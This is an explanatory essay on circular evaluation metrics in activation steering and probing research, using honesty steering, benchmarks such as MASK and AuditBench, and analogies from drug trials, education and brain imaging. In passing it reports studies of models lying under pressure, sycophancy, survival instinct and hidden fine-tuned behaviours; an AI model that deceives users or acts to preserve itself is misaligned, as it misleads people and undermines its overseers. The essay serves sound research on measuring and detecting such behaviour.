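# Circular evaluation metrics in interpretability and steering research

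## What does it mean to measure an intervention instead of its effect?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many stages of calculation before it produces a word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those internal numbers stand for. Steering researchers change them while the model runs to change what the model does. Both groups need scores to judge whether they have succeeded. Some of these scores are circular, meaning that how a researcher built the method wholly or partly determines the score, so it would be high even if the method had no effect of interest.

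Suppose a researcher wants a model to lie less. She gives it honest and dishonest prompts, computes a vector (a list of numbers) that separates the model's internal states in the two cases, and adds that vector to the model's internal state while it answers new questions. She then measures the internal state again and reports that it looks much more "honest" than before. Her report is accurate, but adding the vector was bound to cause this change, so the measurement shows little more than that she added it. She hasn't checked the model's answers, so she doesn't yet know whether it lies less.

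In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven openly available models towards honesty and scored their answers. They used MASK, a set of more than 1,500 examples from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, and compares the two answers. Adding an honesty vector at a single layer raised the honesty score of Mistral-7B from 18.9 to 40.7, but the same kind of edit lowered the score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 27.0 to 24.4 and that of Qwen-2.5-14B from 23.4 to 20.9. A researcher who checked only how closely the models' internal activations resembled the vector would have counted all of these edits as successes.

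### Directions, steering vectors and probes

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the input and the last layer gives the output. The numbers at one layer and one position in the text form an activation, a vector that often has thousands of entries. A direction is a vector in the same space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept or a behaviour, such as honesty. This interpretation is a hypothesis, since the numbers are not labelled.

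Researchers usually get a direction from contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ in the target concept and, ideally, in nothing else. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, with two groups of items instead of matched pairs. The researchers labelled some of their 100 items "derail" and set half of the 100 aside for testing. They averaged the model's activations at layer 40 over the derail items, subtracted the average over the others, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a vector $v$. While the model answered each test prompt, they added $\alpha v$ to its layer 40 activations at every token position, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the intervention. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. A run at $\alpha = 0$ showed what the model did without steering.

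A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. The common logistic form multiplies the activation by a list of weights, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability. The weights are themselves a vector in activation space, so researchers can also use them as a steering direction, but that use needs different evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that an accurate probe for refusal shows that refusal can be read from a layer, not that the layer computes it, and that steering along the probe's direction may not reliably change behaviour even when the probe is very accurate.

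Careful studies often use two safeguards, held-out data and null comparisons. Held-out data are examples that the researcher used neither to build nor to tune the method. A null comparison repeats the procedure where the claimed effect is absent, for instance with a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses both. It fitted a direction for correctness on 200 questions and steered on 617 others. In the model Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points along the learned direction, −0.8 points along a random direction, and −0.3 points along a direction at right angles to the learned one. The last two effects were not distinguishable from zero. An untrained network can also serve as a null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of sentences from film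 reviews with better than trivial accuracy, using activations from a language model with random weights.

### What score would the metric give if the claim were false?

A metric is circular for a claim if it would give the same high score even if the claim were false. The same metric may work well for another claim, so circularity depends on both the metric and the claim.

Back to the honesty vector. Let $a$ be an activation, $d$ the honesty direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. One natural internal score is the projection $a \cdot d$, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. After steering it becomes

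$$(a + \alpha d) \cdot d = a \cdot d + \alpha.$$

The gain is $\alpha$, a number the researcher chose, whether $d$ tracks formal tone or was generated at random.

Philosophers of science have a general version of this test. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the data fit the hypothesis and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. The projection score has zero probability of producing a worse fit when the hypothesis is false.

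On her account, using the same data twice is not always cheating. It depends on whether the score could have come out badly. Somebody who measures a kitchen table with a ruler bases the claim "the table is this long" on the reading, then cites the reading as evidence for the claim. This is fine because a longer table would have given a different reading.

"False" also needs to be defined. An honesty vector might do nothing, or it might make the model terser, more formal, or less willing to commit itself. Comparing the vector with random directions tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect, but it doesn't rule out that the vector changes terseness, formality, or willingness to commit rather than honesty. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, uses swans to illustrate the same gap between refuting one claim and establishing another. One white swan refutes the claim that all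 swans are black, but it hardly establishes that 90% of them are white.

Circular metrics come about in three ways, and they differ in what would repair them.

A score is guaranteed by algebra when it follows from the intervention's formula, as with the projection above. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) describes a method with an even stronger guarantee. The method finds every token whose activation falls on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary and moves that activation to a chosen value in the honest range. The same probe, applied at that layer straight afterwards, would therefore classify no tokens as dishonest.

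A score is guaranteed by fitting when it is high because someone optimised for it, on the same data or with the same instrument. Neuroscientists call a closely related error double dipping. *Representation Tuning* (2024) trains models with an objective that includes the similarity between activations and a target direction, so a high similarity after training would show mainly that the optimisation had worked. The study instead tested the models on true and false factual claims.

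Leakage is a partial form of circularity in which the test passes some of the answer to the model or the method. If a researcher derives a vector for "taboo" from multiple-choice items on which option A always means taboo, the vector may partly be a push towards the letter A, which would raise its score on a test with the same lettering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks for this by changing how the answers are encoded while keeping the vector fixed.

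Testing on held-out data largely addresses the problem when a result is guaranteed by fitting, but not when it is guaranteed by algebra, because the projection rises by $\alpha$ on new prompts exactly as it did on old ones. This is easy to miss because "evaluated on held-out prompts" sounds as if it rules out every problem of this kind.

A study can be slightly circular and still be useful. Góral and colleagues chose the layer and strength of their edits using a quarter of MASK, then reported the average over the whole benchmark, apparently including that quarter. Some of the reported gain could therefore come from tuning. But the results for their vectors could still have been unfavorable, and for the two Qwen models they were.

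### Taking the drug and getting better

In a drug trial, researchers can measure the level of the drug in a patient's blood to confirm that the patient took it, and track recovery to find out whether it worked. Experimenters call a measurement like the blood level a manipulation check. It confirms that the intervention was delivered but doesn't show what it caused. An outcome measure, such as recovery, measures the effect that the claim is about. Psychologists use this distinction routinely. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of an experimenter who shows people a video to make them anxious, then measures their anxiety on a separate scale before drawing conclusions about anxiety's effects.

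HIV prevention trials show how useful a manipulation check can be. Two large trials in women, FEM-PrEP and VOICE, tested tenofovir, a drug that healthy people take to avoid infection, and found no protection. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* notes that the participants had reported excellent adherence. But according to *Evaluating adherence in an active-controlled HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis trial (PrEPVacc)*, laboratories found tenofovir in only 24–30% of samples from those two trials, compared with 67–83% in three trials that did show protection. Most of the women in FEM-PrEP and VOICE had probably not been taking the pills. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* reports a risk reduction of more than 90% where drug levels indicate high adherence.

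Without the laboratory tests, two failed trials might have counted heavily against a good drug. But no regulator would approve a drug because it was found in the blood of people who swallowed it, since a useless drug would be found there too.

A successful manipulation check does not make a large effect likely. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, includes 58 effect sizes from studies with a manipulation check. The check succeeded for 56 of them, and their average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is small and not significantly different from the rest.

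Projecting a steered activation onto its own steering vector is a manipulation check, meaning that it tests whether the intervention was applied. At the layer of the edit, the check is weak because the projection can fail to rise only if the code has a bug. A blood test for a drug in a clinical trial is more informative, since patients may not have taken their pills. The projection is still worth computing once to catch such a bug.

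Some recent steering work measures the intervention and its effect separately. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tries to switch a model's output from one language to another, reports a "dosage", the size of the edit relative to the original activation. Its evidence about the effects of that dose includes 800 pairs of responses that a second language model compared without being told which was steered, and 200 exam questions that test whether the steered model kept its abilities. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, includes several measures of how far and how consistently the internal state moved. These are used only for interpretation and do not affect its verdicts.

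A standing objection to manipulation checks in psychology, raised by Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, is that asking people how anxious they feel can itself change what they do next. Reading a model's activations doesn't change the computation, so the objection mostly doesn't apply here. It does apply if the check consists of asking the model a question in the middle of the conversation under study.

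### When the test matches the lesson

Education researchers have measured a milder version of the same fault. *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009) gives the example of a study in which one group of pupils learns Latin, another does not, and both take a Latin test. The Latin group will score higher, but that is not evidence that schools should teach Latin. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both groups and might provide such evidence. The paper calls a measure treatment-inherent when it covers content that only the experimental group was taught, and treatment-independent when both groups had the same chance to learn the content.

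The researchers used studies that the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government review of teaching programmes, had accepted as sound evidence. They compared effect sizes (the difference between the groups in standard deviations).

| Subject | Studies with a treatment-inherent measure | Mean effect, inherent measures | Mean effect, independent measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | +0.45 | −0.03 |
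| Reading | 10 | +0.51 | +0.06 |

In three of the five mathematics studies that used both kinds of measure, the two showed effects in opposite directions. In one reading study, the test stayed the same and only the comparison group changed. Children who used Daisy Quest, a computer program for teaching the sounds within words, scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had no such lessons, but 0.46 standard deviations lower than children who learned the same material from a teacher.

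These samples are small, and Slavin and Madden had a stake in the argument, since they sorted the measures by the rules of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a competing series of reviews to which Slavin contributed. The general finding has held up in larger collections of studies, though with smaller gaps. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.14 higher on tests the researchers had made themselves. Gilbert and Soland also cite a review by Wolf and Harbatkin, which covered 373 studies according to EdCentral and found gaps of 0.24 to 0.32 within the same study.

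The cause of the gap is less clear. A few questions may match the lessons so closely that pupils improve on them and on little else. Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, attributes 68% of the discrepancy to item-specific effects of this kind. Gilbert and Soland used a different statistic on a different set of trials, and could attribute only about 15% of their gap to differences in the effect across items. Not all researcher-made tests are treatment-inherent, so some of these tests may also have been fair to both groups.

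The comparison with steering is imperfect, because a Latin test after Latin lessons can still go badly if the lessons were very poor. A good result is therefore evidence that the pupils learned some Latin. The projection score can't fail even in that way, so steering looks worse in the comparison. The Clearinghouse's defenders had a point when they replied that alignment between a programme and its test is a matter of degree, and the same is true of leakage in tests of language models. An independent test that barely covers what a programme taught can also miss a real improvement, which is why Slavin and Madden saw a place for inherent measures while a programme is still under development.

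### What a circular score leaves open

A claim supported by a circular score can still be true. Herbster and colleagues used a probe to guide their token-moving method, so the probe was bound to give the result a good score, and its readings alone would have been no evidence that the method worked. But the method did work. Steering along their honesty direction significantly raised scores on MASK and doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench, which uses models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours.

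A score that isn't circular can still be a poor measure. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports steering in seven models trained on wrong answers. The researchers used text embeddings to score each output by its similarity to correct and incorrect reference answers. Steering did not guarantee a particular score, so the measure was not circular. But steering made some of the output incoherent, and embeddings give a similarity score even for gibberish. With 60 responses per condition, small effects and no consistent relation between dose and response, the study concluded that it had no reliable evidence for or against a causal role for the direction.

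More responses and a better scoring rule might fix an experiment like that one, but they would not make the projection score more informative, because it would still equal $\alpha$ after a thousand more prompts.

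## Why does similarity to the injected direction say nothing about success?

Besides the projection, steering researchers report other internal scores that rise automatically: the cosine between the steered activation and the vector, the length of the change in the activation, the consistency of that change across prompts, and the output of a probe. At the layer where researchers add the vector, they can calculate the change in each of these scores with simple algebra before reading any answers.

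### What a constant addition fixes in advance

Adding a steering vector $v$ of length 1 at strength $\alpha$ turns an activation $h$ into

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The projection on $v$ rises by $\alpha$, as before. To get the cosine, split $h$ into a part along $v$, of size $p = h \cdot v$, and a remainder $u$ at right angles to $v$. Steering turns $p$ into $p + \alpha$ and leaves $u$ alone, so

$$\cos(h', v) = \frac{p + \alpha}{\sqrt{(p+\alpha)^2 + \|u\|^2}}.$$

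As $\alpha$ grows, the part of $h$ orthogonal to $v$ matters less, and the cosine between $h + \alpha v$ and $v$ rises toward 1. Any positive $\alpha$ raises the cosine unless $h$ already lay entirely along $v$. So if a researcher reports that steering "increased alignment with the honesty direction" at this layer, the result shows only that $\alpha$ was positive.

The change in the activation is $h' - h = \alpha v$, which does not depend on $h$. Every prompt, whether a tax question or a string of random characters, gets a change of the same length in the same direction. A score for how consistently steering moved the model will therefore be perfect.

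For a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the output after steering is

$$w \cdot h' + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha (w \cdot v),$$

so it moves by $\alpha(w \cdot v)$ on every input. Suppose $w \cdot v$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 20. The output of a logistic probe then rises by 4 on the log-odds scale, which turns a 10% probability of "honest" into 86%. If $w$ is at right angles to $v$, the probe's output can't move at all, even if the model's behaviour has changed completely.

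Fitting the probe by a different method doesn't help much if the training examples are the same. Herbster and colleagues derived two directions from one set of contrasting responses, one from the weights of a logistic classifier and the other from the difference between the two averages. The average cosine between the two directions was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B. For honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, it was 0.80. Someone who steers with one direction and checks with the other will still see most of the guaranteed movement.

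### An activation of length 50

The table shows how three strengths change an activation of length 50 that is at right angles to $v$, so that $p = 0$.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Rise in projection | Length after steering | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 53.9 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 150 | 158.1 | 0.95 |

A plot of the last column would look like a healthy dose-response curve, but no language model was involved in producing it.

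A random $v$ gives almost the same figures, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between a fixed activation and a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in magnitude. Our activation would start with a projection of about 0.8 or −0.8 onto $v$ instead of exactly zero, and at $\alpha = 20$ its cosine with $v$ would be between about 0.36 and 0.38.

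Some real steering vectors are also nearly at right angles to the unsteered activations. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared a vector for suppressing tool use with the unsteered activations of five models. At steps where the models were reasoning, the cosines clustered tightly around zero. At steps where they called a tool, the cosines were mostly negative and more spread out. Adding the vector still raises a negative cosine, but it takes more strength to reach the same value. If the activation in the example began with a cosine of −0.3, it would reach 0.10, 0.59 and 0.94 at the same three strengths.

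### How much of the push survives into later layers?

A researcher could try to escape the algebra by measuring a few layers further on. This helps, but less than one might hope, because of how language models pass information upwards. Each layer adds its results to its input instead of replacing it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) writes a layer with input $X$ and output $Z$ as

$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y)).$$

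MHA is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN rescales its input to a standard size. The bare $X$ and $Y$ in the sums are the residual connections. Now add $\alpha v$ to $X$ and work out the change in the output:

$$Z' - Z = \alpha v + \Delta_{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{MLP}}.$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the changes in what the attention step and the small network contribute. The first term is an exact copy of the push, and it is present regardless of what $v$ represents. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the steering vector as one more increment in a running sum of layer contributions.

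The $\Delta$ terms can reinforce the copy or cancel it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to Llama-3.1-8B and tracked the difference between the steered and unsteered activations from layer to layer. If the injection had not changed the later layers' outputs, the projection of this difference on the injected direction would have stayed at $\alpha$. The projection decayed exponentially, so the changes in those outputs must have opposed the injected direction. This resembles self-repair, in which later components of a model compensate when someone disables an earlier one, as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

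Later layers can undo almost all of a steering change. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which build up a text over a series of denoising steps instead of writing it word by word. It trained probes to estimate how far denoising had progressed, and steered that estimate at layer 6. By the final blocks, the probe readings were almost the same as in an unsteered run, except when the steering aimed at an extreme value. This fading signal helped to explain why steering at early layers had no effect on the model. The later probe readings were useful evidence because the steering did not guarantee that they would change.

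In other models, the effect of the injection persists in later layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) intervened at layer 16 and still found a response at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. It scored the steering by the divergence between the activations and those from a reference dataset, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Plotted against $\alpha$, the divergence was roughly a parabola with its best value in the middle. It is a better score than the projection, which rises with every increase in strength, because it worsens when too strong a push moves the activations away from the reference data again.

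The guarantee can return in later layers if $\alpha$ is very large or if the vector is added at several layers. LN rescales the input to attention and the MLP, so their contributions stay bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes, while the copied term $\alpha v$ grows without limit. As $\alpha$ grows, the cosine with $v$ therefore approaches 1 at every later layer, for any $v$. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* steered at three layers and repeated the addition at every generation step. With this method, a layer can be downstream of one addition and the site of another, so a measurement there includes the newly added vector.

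### Strong, consistent and ineffective

*FaithSteer-BENCH* is the main documented case in which internal scores of this family looked good while control over the model's answers disappeared. For each prompt $i$, let $\Delta h_i$ be the steered activation minus the unsteered one, at a chosen observation layer and at the last token of the prompt. Two of the benchmark's diagnostics are

$$\text{Align} = \mathbb{E}_i \|\Delta h_i\|, \qquad \text{LDC} = \mathbb{E}_i \cos(\Delta h_i, \overline{\Delta h}),$$

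where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over prompts and $\overline{\Delta h}$ is the average shift. LDC stands for latent directional consistency.

Align measures only the length of the shift. The paper describes it as the alignment between the steering vector and the shift, but the steering vector isn't in the formula. A shift of length 60 at right angles to the vector gets the same Align as one straight along it. LDC depends on direction, but it compares each shift with the average shift rather than with the steering vector, so it would also be high if steering moved every prompt in the same wrong direction.

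Align and LDC are both fixed at the point where a constant vector is added, because every $\Delta h_i$ there equals $\alpha v$. Align is then the length of $\alpha v$, and LDC is exactly 1. The published values of LDC are below 1, and Align changes with the type of prompt, so the measurements must come from somewhere after the addition, where poor scores were possible.

The paper reports them for two cases in which the researchers kept the vector and strength fixed and rewrote the questions in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Both cases use two-option questions about refusal. One steered Llama-2-13B-Chat with inference-time intervention (ITI), which takes its direction from a linear classifier. The other steered Gemma-7B with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the activation differences within contrast pairs. Retention is the average probability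 of the target answer on the encoded questions divided by the average on the plain questions.

| | ITI, Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Align, plain → Base64 | 54.73 → 62.40 | 16.86 → 30.75 |
| LDC, plain → Base64 | 0.595 → 0.907 | 0.748 → 0.949 |
| Target answers chosen, plain → Base64 | 76% → 48% | 54% → 46% |
| Retention | 0.653 | 0.828 |
| Verdict on robustness (needs 0.80) | Fail | Pass |

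In the Base64 stress test, ITI's worst case, the shift became longer and much more consistent, but the model went from choosing the target answer about three times in four to about half the time, which is what guessing would give. ITI worked well in the other five stress tests, such as translation into Chinese, with retention never below 0.907.

The raw scores make it hard to accept the paper's treatment of the Gemma-7B case as a comparative success in which the favourable diagnostics match the verdict. The steered Gemma-7B also ended up near chance on the encoded questions. It passed because its average probability started at only 0.58, so the fall to 0.48 was proportionally small. The diagnostics therefore rose in both cases, but the model showed no control over the encoded questions in either.

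The steered models may have failed the Base64 questions because models of this size can't decode them, rather than because of the steering vectors. The paper gives no unsteered scores that would test this. An inability to decode the prompts might also explain the rise in LDC. The encoded prompts share the same instructions and look much alike, so the later layers may respond to the injected vector in much the same way each time. This is a guess, but it fits the results at least as well as the idea that steering became more coherent under stress.

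Comparing methods on plain questions avoids the Base64 problem. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Align was 0.92 for CAA and 59.38 for ITI, about 64 times as high. Yet both methods raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. ITI's larger shift did lower the model's average accuracy on general tests by 11 percentage points, while CAA raised it slightly.

None of this affected the benchmark's ratings, which don't take Align or LDC into account. The researchers concluded that a coherent internal shift does not guarantee robust control.

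### Distance as a record of the dose

Other studies report projections or distances without treating them as measures of success. Herbster and colleagues include a "target distance", the projection onto the steering direction in units of standard deviation, relative to examples that show the desired trait. They use it to describe how strongly each method steers. They measure success with a second language model that scores the answers from 0 to 100, and with outside benchmarks.

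Results from one steering study are a good reason to measure distance to the target separately from steering success. The study compared a uniform method, which steers every token, with two selective ones, the token-moving method and a close variant. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards compassion, the selective methods' target distances were orders of magnitude smaller than the uniform method's. At the chosen settings, the uniform method scored 78 for compassion and the selective methods scored 75 and 71, compared with 25 without steering. For honesty, the token-moving method had roughly a third of the uniform method's distance and scored slightly higher, 77 against 75.

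With the uniform method, target distance kept rising with $\alpha$, as the algebra requires. But at high strengths under compassion steering, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 82% to below 25%, which is about chance level for questions with four options. A ranking based on distance along the compassion vector would have put this model first.

Such measurements can still be useful. If two methods produce the same behaviour with interventions of very different sizes, the sizes are worth knowing because the larger intervention may do more collateral damage. Distances also help other researchers reproduce a result when "strength 4" means different things in different papers. And if steering fails, measuring the late layers can help show whether the injected change faded before reaching them or reached them and made no difference, as it did in *Subliminal Clocks*.

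A measurement at a late layer is more informative when it uses a direction other than the injected one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) added vectors for many different concepts and compared the resulting changes with a single "detection direction", associated with the model's ability to detect steering. For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine with this direction rose steadily from layer 28 to layer 41, with little variation between concepts. The study also plotted noise of the same length as a control. The formula $h + \alpha v$ does not explain why different vectors would all turn towards the same other direction in later layers, so the rise is a finding about the network. It still only describes how the signal moves through the network, and a claim about the model's answers would need separate evidence.

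### Reading the steered text with the vector switched off

Another design removes the added vector $\alpha v$ before measuring. The researcher steers the model and saves the text it writes, then feeds that text to the same model without steering and projects the new activations onto the steering vector. Any rise in the projection therefore has to come from the text.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a reading shows which individual answers the steering had changed. They steered three models towards five behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They placed each activation on a scale where −1 is the average of the training examples without the behaviour and +1 is the average of those with it. They counted a reading above zero as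 a prediction that the answer showed the behaviour.

The second pass is necessary because steering itself changes the reading. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, so adding it once moves an activation by exactly 2 on this scale, from one average to the other. The weakest steering in the experiments added the whole vector once. A reading at the steered token during the steered run would therefore have been positive for almost any prompt, whatever the model went on to answer.

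The second pass also has to cover the whole text. A model normally stores its results for earlier tokens and reuses them as it writes, so if the vector is switched off only at the last moment, the stored results still carry its effects. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* had a similar problem with a score computed over a window of four tokens. One step after the intervention, the window still included the altered activation, and the paper notes that this overlap is a reason to expect the two steps to look alike.

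Hundia and colleagues ran their second pass on the full sequence and compared its readings with the answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and hallucination in all three models, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for sycophancy and survival instinct.

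The high figures are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers reported plain accuracy whenever every steered answer showed the behaviour, which leaves the coefficient undefined. This must have happened for corrigibility in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering moved all 50 test answers to the target side. A reading that was positive for any text would score a perfect 1 in that case.

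The low figures are more informative because steering had worked for one of those behaviours, survival instinct. It raised the share of answers showing survival instinct from 46% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 48% to 80% in Qwen3.5-9B. The vector could therefore change the answers even though the projection on it barely distinguished those that showed the behaviour from those that didn't. The training examples for survival instinct and sycophancy overlapped much more along the vector than those for the other three behaviours, so the projection was a poor measure of these two behaviours from the start.

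In open-ended writing, the agreement varied widely across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. Hundia and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice results look cleaner partly because the format has a fixed set of answers and a single token to read.

This design removes the algebraic guarantee, but the same vector still does both the steering and the measuring. A vector meant to capture malice, for example, might be built from responses in which a model plays a villain. If it mostly captures gloom, steering with it will produce gloomy text, the unsteered model will represent that text as gloomy, and the projection will be high even if the text contains no malice. The second pass can't reveal the error because it measures the text with the same faulty vector. New prompts won't help either, because gloomy text projects highly on a gloom vector wherever it comes from. Hundia and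 colleagues could detect a mismatch only because they also had labels that didn't depend on the vector: the chosen option in the multiple-choice tests and another model's score in the open-ended ones.

An unsteered model can also check steered text without using the vector. Herbster and colleagues gave their steered responses to the unsteered model, with a prompt asking for good behaviour, and measured how improbable each successive token was under that model. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty with the uniform method, this improbability rose at high strengths while the target distance kept growing. The check can therefore count against a steering method, which the distance never does. But it measures how natural the text is for a well-behaved model, so a fluent, plausible lie could still score well.

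## When is a probe's accuracy guaranteed in advance?

A researcher can get a circular score without changing a model, by training a probe on its activations and reporting an accuracy that was guaranteed to be high before she chose the labels. This can happen because a linear probe has a weight for every entry in an activation, and with thousands of weights it can fit almost any set of labels.

### Coin flips in 4,096 dimensions

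Take 100 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and flip a coin to label each one "honest" or "deceptive". Let the activations be the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ be the list of labels, written as +1 and −1. A linear probe gets every label right if some list of weights $w$ satisfies

$$Xw = y.$$

This equation puts 100 conditions on 4,096 unknown weights. Unless one activation happens to be an exact weighted sum of others, a solution exists for every possible $y$, for instance

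$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The probe is 100% accurate on these activations, and it would have been however the coins had landed. On 100 new activations with new coin flips, the same probe would get about half right.

In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate any three points by colour, however they are coloured, as long as they don't all lie on one line. In general, $n-1$ dimensions are enough for $n$ points. With more points, some labellings can't be separated, but a random labelling is still more likely than not to be separable until the number of points reaches about twice the number of dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B that is about 8,200 activations, and many probing datasets are smaller.

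Steering researchers often use the difference between two group averages instead of fitted weights, and this direction has the same weakness. Suppose the 100 activations are pure noise, with independent entries of variance 1 and 50 activations under each label. Each activation contributes a fiftieth of its own group's average, which moves its projection on the difference about 82 units (4,096 divided by 50) towards the correct side. The other 99 activations add random variation of only about 13 units. A plot of the training activations along the direction would therefore show two separate clusters, even though the direction represents nothing. The entries of real activations are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

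### What happened in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to train classifiers on brain scans. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Neuroscientists already knew not to score a classifier on its training data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published study that had done so. The common mistake came earlier, when researchers chose which measurements to analyse.

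They demonstrated it with functional MRI (fMRI), which records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects from different categories and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers tried to decode both the category and the task from activity in the inferior temporal cortex.

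Researchers in a brain-imaging study used data from all the scanning runs to select every voxel in one brain region whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. They decoded both category and task with more than 90% accuracy, but got equivalent results when they ran the same analysis on randomly generated numbers.

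The researchers divided the data cleanly into odd and even runs, but only after using all the runs to choose the voxels. Among many voxels of pure noise, a few will by chance respond to the conditions in the same way in both halves, and a search through all the runs picks them out. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test runs, the results changed.

| Data | Voxels chosen with all the data | Voxels chosen independently |
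|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Equivalent to the real scans | Chance (50%) |
| Real scans, task | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Real scans, category | Above 90% | About 75% |

So one finding disappeared and the other held up with a lower score. A reader could not have predicted from the original scores which finding would hold up.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result. In a milder simulation, they correctly located an active region and then measured it on the same data. A nonexistent difference came out as significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, about four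 times as often as it should.

Researchers with little data can use cross-validation, which holds out a different portion for testing each time and trains on the rest. But they have to repeat the selection in every round using only the training portion, or the test portion again influences what they test.

### Picking the best of 32 layers

For language models, the nearest equivalent of choosing voxels is choosing a layer. Suppose that none of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B contains any information about deception. A researcher trains a probe at each layer, tests all 32 probes on the same 100 items, half of them deceptive, and reports the best score. Each score behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, which averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are independent, the best of the 32 will average about 60%. A single probe has only about a 3% chance of scoring that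 high by luck, so the result looks significant, but at least one of the 32 will score that high about three times in five.

The inflation grows with the number of scores to pick from. With five kinds of probe at each of the 32 layers, the researcher has 160 scores, and the best would average about 63%. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent. A larger test set also reduces it. With 1,000 items, the best of 32 layers would average about 53%. Picking a layer on the test set therefore can't raise a chance-level score to 95%, but it matters for weak results and for close comparisons between methods.

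In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, for example, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and reported the best-performing layer for each combination of model and probe. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank examples in reverse. Their probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96 on simple factual statements, and choosing the best layer could account for very little of that.

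Avoiding the problem entirely takes almost no extra work. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data and fixed their choice of layer before using the evaluation sets.

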